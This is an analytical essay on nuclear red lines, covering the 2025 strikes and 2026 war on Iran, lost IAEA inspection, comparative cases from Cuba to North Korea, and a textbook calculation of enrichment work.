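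Israel had no bombs that could destroy Fordow, which was built inside a mountain. In the early hours of 22 June, American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen heavy bombs designed for buried targets, twelve on Fordow and two on Natanz, while cruise missiles hit Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

Iran had held a threshold capability for some years by then, so that alone does not explain the timing. C, the attacker's cost, had fallen sharply. In her March testimony Gabbard noted that the war in Gaza had weakened both Iran's defences and the armed groups it supported. Hezbollah's rockets in Lebanon had once protected Iran by threatening the cities of an American ally, somewhat as North Korea's artillery does. In 2024, while Iran was adding to its uranium, Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, destroyed much of the group's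 arsenal, and then knocked out many of Iran's air defences.

### How much the bombs destroyed

Trump said at once that the strikes had "totally obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. According to PISM, the DIA thought Iran could restore its capabilities in three to four months, while the CIA judged that Iran would need at least 12 to 24 months to build a first warhead. PISM adds that some outside experts thought 8 to 12 months more realistic for a warhead. The agencies' estimates differed partly because restoring some enrichment is a smaller task than producing a warhead. The estimates also depended on whether Iran could dig out its uranium, which nobody knew.

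Later evidence supports the view that the plants themselves were wrecked. Albright and colleagues studied satellite images five months after the war and concluded that Iran could not enrich uranium or make centrifuges in any significant quantity. Nobody had repaired the electricity supply at Natanz, and soil still blocked the tunnel entrances at Fordow. The bombing had also destroyed the Isfahan plant that turned uranium into gas for centrifuges. Rebuilding it would take imported equipment that Iran now largely cannot get because of sanctions.

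They also found work under way at sites the bombing had missed or only partly damaged. Iran had reopened one of three entrances to a tunnel complex at Isfahan and put up thick barriers that would stop a cruise missile from flying straight in. Construction continued at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, where Iran had said it would assemble centrifuges. At Parchin, a building that Israel had destroyed in 2024 was nearly complete again and held a large cylindrical chamber that might be suitable for testing the explosives in a bomb. At three other sites linked to weapons work, crews had cleared the rubble, either to salvage equipment or to remove evidence.

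Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, thought that the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had probably survived, along with some centrifuges. Even if the strikes had put nine-tenths of that uranium permanently beyond reach, that might not have been enough, because the remaining 44 kilograms would still be close to the amount needed for one bomb. In the strike inequality, r (the drop in the project's chance of success) was high for the enrichment plants, at least for a few years, but unknown for the uranium.

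### The loss of inspection

Before the strikes, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iran's enrichment plants and measured their output. They had had much less access since 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, but they still knew the amount and location of its declared uranium. Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes and later let inspectors back only into undamaged facilities, such as the Bushehr power reactor.

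In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections at the bombed sites. Britain, France and Germany were already reviving the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted, and these returned at the end of the month. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void and took no steps to carry it out. On 20 November the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution demanding full cooperation, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement.

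Iran has a self-interested reason to keep inspectors out, since doubt about the uranium gives it leverage. It also has a reason that other states in its position might share, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is and which tunnels are intact would help anyone planning another raid. In September 2026 Iran told the agency that expecting routine inspections under continuous attack was "irrational", according to Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Western governments reply that Iran's treaty obligations still apply and that nothing technical prevents a visit.

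The loss also matters to the attackers, for the reasons in Debs and Monteiro's model of poorly observed programmes. Bombing the plants had reduced what Iran could do in the short term but made any later attempt to build a weapon harder to notice.

### The war of 2026

By the winter Iran and the United States still disagreed about enrichment. Trump wanted Iran to stop enriching entirely, while an adviser to Khamenei said Iran would negotiate over the level of enrichment but would not give it up. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of anti-government protesters. The United States then assembled its largest force in the region since 2003, and the two governments held further talks in February. In his State of the Union address that month, Trump said that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme, which he had been describing as obliterated.

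The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, while the talks were still under way, and killed Khamenei on the first day. Trump said he wanted the government overthrown, and cited its killing of protesters, its support for groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah, and decades of attacks on Americans. The White House gave several reasons for the attack, including an imminent nuclear threat (ABC News, 2026). On 4 March Trump told congressional leaders that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks.

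The president's own intelligence director, Gabbard, gave a very different account in her prepared testimony of 18 March, which said Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June 2025 (Hall and Schneid 2026, *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*). She skipped that passage when she read the statement aloud, and said time was running long. Asked whether the agencies had found an imminent nuclear threat, she said only the president could determine what was imminent. One of her senior deputies, Joe Kent, had resigned the day before, writing that Iran posed no such threat. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his agency had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb.

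The two-week claim is also hard to defend on technical grounds. The shortest breakout estimates from before June 2025 assumed working centrifuges and excluded the time needed to make a weapon. In February 2026 Iran had no enrichment plant known to be running. It could in principle have made a bomb without enriching its uranium further. Edwin Lyman, a physicist quoted in Scientific American's *U.S.’s and Israel’s war with Iran leaves uranium stockpiles uncertain*, said the 60 per cent stock would allow several bombs with significant yields, though Davenport notes that such a device would be large and unwieldy. This is a reason to worry about the uranium, but it is not evidence that Iran was assembling a bomb.

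The choice of targets also suggests that enforcing the nuclear line was only part of the war's purpose. PISM counted just two strikes on Natanz in the first month and none on Fordow or the Isfahan tunnels, although Israel said it had destroyed a secret weapons site elsewhere. Further air strikes could do little about the buried uranium. Removing it would have required landing commandos, nuclear specialists and heavy equipment, with at least a battalion to guard them while they dug. PISM thought that even after such an operation, Iran might keep enough uranium for three or four bombs.

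Iran responded to the attack by firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. It also stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil. Pakistan arranged a two-week ceasefire that began on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. When Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely, the United States kept the blockade in place.

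On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that lifted the blockades and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final settlement. Iran pledged not to build a nuclear weapon, much as it had in 2015. Grossi said the following week that the pledge would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, before the negotiators had agreed on verification or a final settlement.

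By September the United States was blockading Iran again. Negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz in exchange for an end to the blockade, as Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *US, Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz and end US blockade* (2026). Indirect talks continued in early November, according to Gulf News' *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war*. The bargaining had moved far from enrichment. Closing the strait had given Iran new leverage during the war, and the first step under discussion was for both sides to lift the restrictions on shipping they had imposed since February.

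### What outsiders know of the programme now

In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant, its status, or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in the tunnel complex there, which American missiles hit in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began, but they have never seen it.

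The agency also still lists 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but it has been unable to verify that figure since before the strikes. Its guidelines call for checking such material every month. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly complained that the agency had lost track of the stock for a year and a half. Iran has not said what happened to the uranium.

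In March Grossi said that more than half of the stock was at Isfahan, and his remarks suggested that the containers at Fordow and Natanz were damaged or buried. Satellite pictures from January had led some analysts to think that Iran might be recovering uranium at Isfahan. PISM looked at later images and thought that Iran had not yet done so and seemed in no hurry. These judgements are based on tunnel entrances and vehicle tracks, which cannot show what is inside a container.

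In November, Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Trump was publicly threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities (Newsday, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran said it remained committed to resuming inspections once conditions allowed. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent.

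### Whether enforcement worked

As far as anyone outside the country knows, Iran has no bomb. Its three known operating enrichment plants are badly damaged or destroyed. Its enrichment programme, which had been adding a bomb's worth of 60 per cent uranium about every month, has stopped. Many of its leading nuclear scientists are dead. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist quoted by Scientific American, said in March that Iran could not now acquire nuclear weapons quickly. For anyone who thought Iran's leaders were bound to use their capability eventually, this is a real gain, perhaps of several years.

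But American intelligence agencies did not think Iran had decided to build a bomb in 2025, so the bombing alone can't explain why Iran didn't have one in 2026. The bombing did reduce Iran's capability, but that gain has to be weighed against the missing uranium and the absence of inspectors. When the war began, three specialists at the Arms Control Association, including Davenport, argued that it was "not justifiable on nonproliferation grounds" and would make the material's whereabouts more uncertain. Nine months later, that prediction has held up. Their objection applies most strongly to the 2026 war, because most of the damage to the enrichment plants dates from June 2025.

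The second attack also led to far more harm. Twelve days of fighting in 2025 killed more than a thousand people in Iran, by its government's count, and about thirty in Israel. The war since February has killed thousands more, civilians as well as soldiers. It has drawn in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, restarted the war between Israel and Hezbollah, and intensified the one in Yemen.

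By mid-March, crude oil had risen above $100 a barrel several times, from about $67 before the attack. The disruption became the largest in the oil market's history and raised the cost of living around the world. By November, the Pentagon put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion. The Republicans lost control of Congress that month, and many observers partly blamed the war and its effect on prices. Iran's government survived. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and in March Gabbard described the regime as intact but "largely degraded".

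In the strike inequality, a C that large is justified only if qrL is also large. The evidence for q was weaker in 2026 than in 2025, and r was smaller because the easiest targets were already gone. The inequality leaves out the war's other aims. Someone who highly valued the fall of the Iranian government might still have judged the attempt worthwhile, but that argument is separate from enforcing a ban on a weapon.

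It is harder to judge whether Iran now wants a bomb more than it did. PISM says Iran's threshold capability was meant to deter Israel and the United States, and thinks the war has shown that this policy was foolish. The stockpile alarmed Iran's enemies without giving it the protection of a weapon. Influential factions may conclude that only a finished arsenal would deter another attack. Khamenei, who is now dead, had withheld permission to build a weapon, according to American intelligence.

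The strikes also made trying for a bomb more dangerous, and the target's inequality from earlier in this history can give a sense of how the two effects compare. Suppose Iran now thinks it has a 0.9 chance of being struck and stopped if it tries for a bomb (s_d), and a 0.6 chance of being struck even if it doesn't (s_c). If the harm from a strike (H) is 60, holding back is worth 18 to Iran, because it lowers the chance of a strike by 0.3. If the bomb is worth 50, trying for one is worth only 5, because the chance of success is 0.1. The bomb's value would have to more than triple, to over 180, for trying to be the better choice. These numbers are invented, but they fit a government that has been slow to dig out its uranium and unwilling to give it up.

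The result is sensitive to s_c. If Iran raised its estimate of s_c from 0.6 to 0.85, holding back would be worth only 3, and even a bomb worth 50 would justify the risk. Iran has now been attacked twice during negotiations, and American officials have given it little reason to lower that estimate. On 1 December 2026 Trump said the United States was not seeking an agreement "in any way, shape, or form". Three days later, at a defence conference in California, he repeated that Iran would never have a nuclear weapon and said of its leaders, "we're waiting for them". The Jerusalem Post's report on the speech, *Donald Trump*, notes that he did not specify what he wanted Iran to do.

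## What the declarations achieved across the cases

The table below sets the cases side by side, with China included as the case without a public threat.

| Case | What the declarer forbade | When it did so | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet ground-to-ground missiles | Three months after Moscow's decision | Quarantine and threat of invasion | Moscow withdrew the missiles in return for two concessions |
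| China, 1963–64 | Nothing in public | – | None | First test in 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Weapons of mass destruction in enemy hands | The day after the raid | Israel bombed the reactor | Secret programme, but no bomb by 1991 |
| Pakistan, 1984 | Enrichment above 5 per cent, in private | After enrichment had begun | None until aid ended in 1990 | Tests in 1998 |
| North Korea, 1993–2017 | A bomb, then its transfer, then a long-range missile | Later in the programme each time | No use of force | Eight-year plutonium freeze, then bombs and missiles |
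| Iraq, 2002–03 | Weapons of mass destruction | A decade after Iraq had ended its nuclear programme | Invasion | No weapons found |
| Libya, 2003 | The same | After the programme had begun | Sanctions and an intercepted shipment | Libya gave up its nuclear programme |
| Syria, 2007 | The same as for Iraq in 1981 | About 20 years before the reactor | Israel bombed the reactor | No bomb |
| Iran, 2003–15 | A weapon (United States); a bomb's worth of 20 per cent uranium (Israel) | After work on enrichment had begun | Sanctions and sabotage | Limits agreed in 2015 |
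| Iran, 2018–26 | A weapon, then all enrichment | With the programme well advanced | Air strikes in 2025, war in 2026 | Wrecked plants, missing uranium, no known bomb |

Only two of these projects, Syria's reactor and the secret programme that Iraq started after the 1981 raid, began after the declaration that forbade them. Both defied the Begin doctrine. In the other cases the target had already committed itself or, like Iraq in 2003, had already stopped. The table therefore mostly records compellence, and it can't include governments that heard a threat and never started a project.

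None of the countries whose nuclear programs Israel or the United States bombed has a nuclear weapon, while China, Pakistan and North Korea, whose programs they did not bomb, all do. This comparison makes force look more effective than it was, because the attackers chose easier targets. Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main facility, and that neither was close to a bomb. China and North Korea were much harder targets.

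### When governments attack, and what they gain

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In their statistical tests, past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target, and divergent foreign-policy interests each made this more likely. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation seemed to make little difference.

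Other researchers later reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is uncertain.

The finding about retaliation and condemnation should be read with care because the data include strikes that governments planned and then dropped. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that fear of international condemnation was one reason. If the statistics count serious planning and actual attacks together, India appears as a state that this fear did not deter. The study is better evidence about which rivalries lead to plans for a strike than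 about which plans leaders carry out. China and North Korea were autocracies that had fought the United States, and American officials planned strikes on both but did not carry them out.

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did less, because they often missed or because the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. The most successful strikes came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least justification. The average for peacetime attacks is a rough guide, because there have been few of them and historians still dispute what the best known, on Osirak, achieved. Attacks may also be getting more common, since Horschig, in *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, finds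 an overall upward trend in preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023.

These studies measure attacks, but a declaration could matter without one. It could discourage a rival from starting a programme, slow an existing programme or drive it into hiding, prepare allies and voters for force, or commit the government that made the declaration.

### Deterring a start

The best evidence on deterrence concerns American sanctions. Saunders and colleagues report Nicholas Miller's figures, which show that sanctions stopped only 3 of 22 nuclear weapons programmes already under way. Miller argues that a successful threat of sanctions would produce this low rate, because the governments most afraid of sanctions never start a programme.

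Suppose 40 governments want nuclear weapons, and 30 of them rely on the United States for trade, aid or protection. Washington credibly threatens sanctions. Twenty-seven of those 30 drop the idea, and the other three go ahead because they underestimate the penalty. The ten governments that don't rely on the United States also go ahead, so an observer sees 13 programmes. Washington then imposes sanctions on all 13. Two of the three governments that miscalculated give up, but the ten continue. Sanctions seem to have worked in 2 cases out of 13, or 15 per cent, but the threat and the sanctions together have stopped 29 of the 40 governments.

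An ineffective threat of sanctions could leave the same visible record as an effective one. If only 13 governments had ever wanted a bomb, sanctions would still have stopped 2 of the 13, but the threat would have deterred no others. To find out whether the threat worked, a researcher has to study the countries that never started a weapons program.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examines these sanctions using a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s the United States began to impose them regularly, under laws that made the threat credible. After that, only inward-looking regimes with little to lose from American sanctions pursued the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan, which depended heavily on Washington, had started their weapons programs earlier, when they had less reason to expect a penalty, and both gave way under pressure.

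The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also new in the same decade, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls. Miller finds a similar pattern after accounting for treaty membership. But Fuhrmann, a reviewer in the forum by Saunders and colleagues, replies that the treaty's existence may have changed the behaviour of every state, including non-members.

Miller provides fairly strong evidence that a penalty written into law deters countries that depend on the state imposing it. This is much weaker evidence that public threats of force deter enemies, who have fewer ties to lose and may want a bomb because somebody is threatening them.

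### Slowing a programme, or hiding it

*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, counts at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force against nuclear programmes. Pauly studied South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran using government archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. In these cases, the obstacle was more often doubt that complying would bring relief than doubt about the threat.

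South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons, so they refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. American and British negotiators eased a similar fear in Libya by privately showing Gaddafi's government what they already knew about its purchases, so admitting to those purchases would not incriminate it further. Before the 2015 agreement, Obama's officials separated the nuclear sanctions on Iran from those over missiles and foreign policy. Miller (2019) recommends prioritising the nuclear issue instead of withholding sanctions relief until a government changes its behaviour in many other areas.

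The conclusion of Pauly's book, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, applies the argument to Cuba, citing Fursenko and Naftali's finding that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's letter of 27 October without the trade for the missiles in Turkey. On this reading, which Pauly acknowledges is a minority view, the promise not to invade was enough. The book also describes a case where the threat was beyond doubt. In 2017 hackers locked files on 230,000 computers and demanded payment, but gave victims little reason to think paying would recover anything. After a week about 300 had paid. Some victims presumably had copies of their files, so mistrust may not explain all the refusals.

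Pauly's argument fits the cases of Cuba, Libya, Iraq in 2003 and the 2015 agreement with Iran well. It explains less about Pakistan and North Korea, where the threat was weak. It is also unclear whether assurances lead to deals, because negotiators may offer them when a deal is already close.

Iran's behaviour in 2003 is the hardest case for the theory, because Iran cut back its weapons work out of fear and without any assurance. Pauly argues in *When Do Threats Work?* that the concession was only partial and that Iran moved to underground and more deniable work. Any declarer can mistake a programme that has gone into hiding for one that has stopped.

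There is good evidence that targets adjust to threats. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, notes that governments seeking a bomb since the 1960s have often assembled the parts of a weapons capability in ways meant to reduce the risk of attack. Some targets slow their work, which gives the declarer time. The clearest example is Iran's handling of its 20 per cent uranium after Netanyahu's speech. Others hide their work, as Syria did with its disguised reactor, and the declarer is then less likely to find what it wants to stop.

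### Preparing allies and the public

Leaders seem to believe that announcing a justification makes force more acceptable. In a memoir passage quoted by Fuhrmann, George W. Bush explained that he refused to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 partly because attacking "with no warning or announced justification" would cause severe blowback. Israel then bombed the reactor without a public warning, and few leaders condemned the raid.

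The other cases don't show a consistent benefit either. Bush spent months making a public case against Iraq and still failed to win over several allies. Obama's promise to stop an Iranian bomb may have helped delay an Israeli attack, and Israel's threats may have helped win support for sanctions, but both governments also used private diplomacy. This evidence comes from individual episodes with several plausible causes, so it is weaker than the evidence on sanctions.

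### Binding the declarer

The tapes of Kennedy's meetings are the best direct evidence that a declaration can bind the leader who makes it. North Korea is the best evidence that this effect has limits, since three presidents set red lines there and none attacked when North Korea crossed them. The embarrassment of backing down matters little compared with the possible destruction of Seoul.

A leader's existing beliefs may matter more. In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark (2021) uses archives to compare five American presidents and three Israeli prime ministers, and argues that only leaders who think the spread of nuclear weapons is destabilising will consider preventive force. Kennedy and Johnson are a useful comparison because they faced the same Chinese programme about a year apart. Kennedy had long feared that one new nuclear power would lead to others, and doubted that anyone could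 deter Mao. Johnson had more faith in deterrence and let China's first nuclear test go ahead.

Volpe, reviewing an earlier article by Whitlark, raises several difficulties. Johnson inherited the studies that Kennedy had ordered, so he didn't need to ask for new ones, and he may have concluded that it was too late to stop China. Few American officials since the Cold War have been relaxed about new nuclear powers, so optimism can't explain why attacks remain rare. George H. W. Bush's administration included well-known pessimists such as Dick Cheney, but it still ruled out force against North Korea to protect its diplomacy.

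The table shows another difficulty with Whitlark's theory. George W. Bush invaded Iraq in 2003 but refused to bomb Syria in 2007. His general view of nuclear weapons probably changed little in between, but his confidence in American intelligence did change. The theory is more useful for explaining which leaders ask for a plan of attack than which plans they approve. It also suggests that a declaration may lose force when the leader who made it leaves office, because a successor may not share the fear behind it.

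Binding also has a drawback. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly suggests that some voters who would punish a leader for backing down may want the target punished even if it complies. Depending on those voters makes a leader's threat more believable, but it also makes it harder for the target to believe that complying will spare it.

### Two declarations not yet tested

The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have listed "Taiwan's acquisition of nuclear weapons" among the circumstances in which Beijing has historically indicated it might use force. That wording is the Pentagon's summary, and China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 does not mention nuclear weapons. The law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if major incidents occur that would entail secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted.

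Taiwan has no known nuclear weapons programme today, but American pressure ended its last one, so its restraint is poor evidence that China's threat works. The threat also comes with little assurance, because Taiwan could stay non-nuclear and still be attacked over independence.

Russia's declaration concerns Ukraine. On 17 October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had told Trump that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO, and then said that Ukraine was choosing NATO. The next day Vladimir Putin said Russia would not allow a Ukrainian bomb under any circumstances. On 28 November, after press reports that some Western officials had discussed giving Ukraine nuclear weapons, he said that if Ukraine became a nuclear power Russia would use "all means of destruction" available to it. He did not say which step towards a bomb would trigger that response.

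Ukraine had even less reason than Taiwan to expect safety from complying. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, after Russia, the United States and Britain had promised to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it anyway. Pauly cites research finding that the death penalty does not deter someone who has already committed one murder from committing more, because the murderer has almost nothing more to lose. A country already under invasion is in a somewhat similar position, which may be why Putin threatened something worse than the existing war. But Ukraine has no plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and it relies on Western governments that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. It would have strong reasons not to build them even if Putin had said nothing.

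## Where to draw the line: a finished weapon or the ability to build one

Putin did not say what Ukraine would have to do to trigger a Russian strike, and American warnings to Iran often did not name a trigger either. There are many possible triggers. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024), written for JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, lists thirteen steps towards a bomb that Iran could still take, from installing more centrifuges to testing a device. Noronha notes that the steps need not come in a fixed order. The ability to build a bomb comes in degrees, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) notes that specialists have never agreed where the "threshold" lies.

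### Four ways a line can be weak

The political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller argue that a red line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable, and that a rival exploits each weakness differently.

A line is arbitrary if nothing important changes at the point where the declarer draws it. The rival can edge across such a line, because being slightly past it looks hardly worse than being slightly short of it. Schelling made a similar point about poison gas. Both sides can recognise a limit of "no gas", but if the limit were "some gas", they would probably argue about how much.

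If a line is imprecise, the rival can advance into the disputed area and deny having crossed the line. In the 1960s Israel promised the United States that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. During talks in November 1968 on the sale of American fighter aircraft, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a weapon that had been neither tested nor publicised had not been introduced. By most accounts Israel had already assembled its first devices.

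An incomplete line leaves the rival another route to the weapon. Reagan's 1982 list of what Pakistan must not do covered plutonium but not uranium enrichment, and Pakistan was enriching uranium. If a line is unverifiable, the declarer can't see the rival cross it, so the rival crosses it in secret. Fixing one fault can make another worse. A line that closes every route to a bomb has to cover work on explosives and computer models, which is much harder to observe than a reactor.

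### Four possible triggers

A nuclear test is the clearest trigger available, because an explosion has either happened or it hasn't. Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, say that a worldwide network of sensors now makes a secret test practically impossible. But a ban on testing leaves large gaps. A country can try out a bomb's design without a nuclear explosion, and by Noronha's count, Pakistan carried out 24 of these "cold tests" between 1983 and 1994. A country can also dispute what a test was for. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and Lebovic notes that the reaction abroad was milder than in 1998, when India tested openly for military purposes.

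A ban on assembling a weapon comes closest to what the declaring country fears, but it is very hard to verify. Discussing the possibility that Iran would stop just short of a bomb, Robert Gates, a former American defence secretary, asked, "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" The ban is also imprecise, because a country can make all the parts and keep them in separate buildings. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's nuclear organisation, compared a bomb to a car that needs a chassis, an engine, a steering wheel and a gearbox. He said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, but that each served its own purpose.

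An enrichment level is precise, and inspectors with access to a plant can measure it, but it is arbitrary. Uranium at 61 per cent is no more dangerous than uranium at 60, and nothing sudden happens at 90. In January 2023 Iran produced a very small amount at 84 per cent, close enough to weapons grade to alarm other governments. A limit on the level is also incomplete unless it covers quantity. Noronha observed in 2024 that Iran had little room to enrich further without risking an attack, but a great deal of room to accumulate uranium at the levels it had already reached. Iran had 142 kilograms at 60 per cent that May, and about three times as much when the bombing began a year later.

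The remaining option is to forbid enrichment and reprocessing altogether. A total ban is less arbitrary than a limit that allows some of either, and a single centrifuge plant is enough to show a breach. But finding the plant is difficult. Iran admitted to its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow only after others had found out about them.

### Is enough uranium as good as a bomb?

In 2012, Obama drew the line at Iran acquiring a nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu drew it at the capability to make one. Many American politicians sided with Netanyahu, including the Republican presidential candidate, Mitt Romney. Hymans and Gratias argue that the two positions rest on different predictions about whether Iran would test a weapon. Netanyahu's position treats about 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, the IAEA's "significant quantity", as equivalent to a bomb. This makes sense only if Iran could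 turn the uranium into working weapons without testing one. Obama's position assumes that Iran would conduct a test before relying on a nuclear arsenal, which would reveal that it had the bomb.

They side with Obama, mostly because of the historical record. Ten countries have had nuclear weapons, and in their view only Israel almost certainly deployed them without a test. North Korea shows how misleading a stock of material can be. From the early 1990s American officials credited it with one or two weapons based on its estimated plutonium, but its first test, in 2006, largely failed. Japan has separated enough plutonium for thousands of bombs and has built none. In December 1999 the CIA told President Clinton that it could no longer rule out an Iranian bomb. The agency had no new intelligence and had only reconsidered its inability to prove that Iran hadn't bought the material in the former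 Soviet Union.

Israel's path was also unusual. France reportedly shared data from its own tests. The United States agreed in 1969 to tolerate an unacknowledged Israeli bomb, and no neighbour had a nuclear weapon that Israel needed to deter openly. Iran had none of these advantages. It also tended to test what it built. Hymans and Gratias counted 35 flights of its medium-range missiles and space rockets between 1998 and 2012, many of which failed and most of which were announced.

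The missile record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a missile flight would not have ended Iran's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or removed all doubt about its intentions. South Africa is also an awkward case, because it built six bombs and has always denied testing one. Hymans and Gratias answer that it probably took part in a secret test in 1979, but the evidence is circumstantial. South Africa's bombs fired one piece of enriched uranium into another, a simple design that engineers can trust without a full test. Hymans and Gratias thought this mattered little for Iran, which seemed to prefer a more complicated design that needs less uranium. Brewer reports that in late 2024 or early 2025 Iran began exploring faster ways to make a crude device. If those reports are right, Iran had become more likely to skip a test than it was in 2013.

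A larger difficulty is deciding when to stop a country, which is a different question from when it has become a nuclear power. Lebovic points out that Iran could hide and scatter its enriched uranium, build several inefficient bombs and test one. The test would show that Iran was a nuclear power, but an attacker would then face more targets than before and possibly nuclear retaliation.

### How much of the work is already done

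The case for an earlier line depends on how enrichment works. To calculate how many separative work units a job needs, engineers first give each batch of uranium a value, V, that depends only on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is the value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what enters it, with each batch multiplied by its mass in kilograms:

work = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

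Making 1 kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 218 kilograms of feed and 193 units of separative work, if the plant discards its waste at 0.3 per cent. Starting from uranium already enriched to 5 per cent, it takes only 19 kilograms of feed and 56 units of work. The other 137 units, or 71 per cent of the total, go into reaching 5 per cent.

The table shows the same calculation for one significant quantity, about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The last column assumes a plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year, roughly that of a thousand of Iran's advanced centrifuges.

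| Starting material | Amount needed | Work remaining | Share of work done | Time to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | 0% | 13 months |
| 5 per cent | 530 kg | 1,540 units | 71% | 16 weeks |
| 20 per cent | 126 kg | 510 units | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60 per cent | 42 kg | 126 units | 98% | 9 days |

Noronha's estimate is slightly lower, with 95 per cent of the work done by the time uranium is enriched to 60 per cent. A plant that leaves more uranium-235 in its waste needs more starting material but less work, so the same thousand centrifuges could finish in under five days if they started with 49 kilograms instead of 42. Real plants would lose some time reconnecting their centrifuges.

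A country with enough 60 per cent uranium could therefore make its bomb material between two of the monthly checks that the IAEA's guidelines call for. It would still have to build the weapon. Brewer and Miller estimated in 2021 that Iran would need another year or two to produce one that a missile could carry. They add that inspectors do not track this work, and that it is much harder to detect and stop than enrichment. Once the material has left the plant, an attacker has to find a few dozen kilograms of metal and some workshops. A declarer that waits for a finished weapon therefore loses the chance to strike the targets it knows best, and has to rely on its spies to find the others.

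Spies did fairly well in Iran's case. According to Brewer, American and Israeli intelligence agencies noticed around March 2024 that Iranian scientists were doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that could help them build a bomb. But few governments are so thoroughly penetrated by spies, and American agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq.

### Whether technical limits miss the point

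Lebovic thinks arguments over enrichment levels and stockpiles distract from a disagreement about what Iran wants. People who doubt that a bomb would serve Iran's aims prefer a line that is vague or that Iran is far from crossing. People who expect Iran to use a bomb for aggression or blackmail want a line that Iran would cross sooner. Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear industries than Iran and, by several technical measures, could build a bomb more easily, but nobody threatens to attack them.

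He draws a parallel with the Cold War, when Americans argued at length about how many warheads Soviet missiles could carry and how the Soviet Union might cheat on treaties. Their underlying disagreement was about Soviet intentions. When Moscow accepted on-site inspections in 1987 and later agreed to cut its land-based missiles, American fears subsided, although the Soviet nuclear force was still structured much as before.

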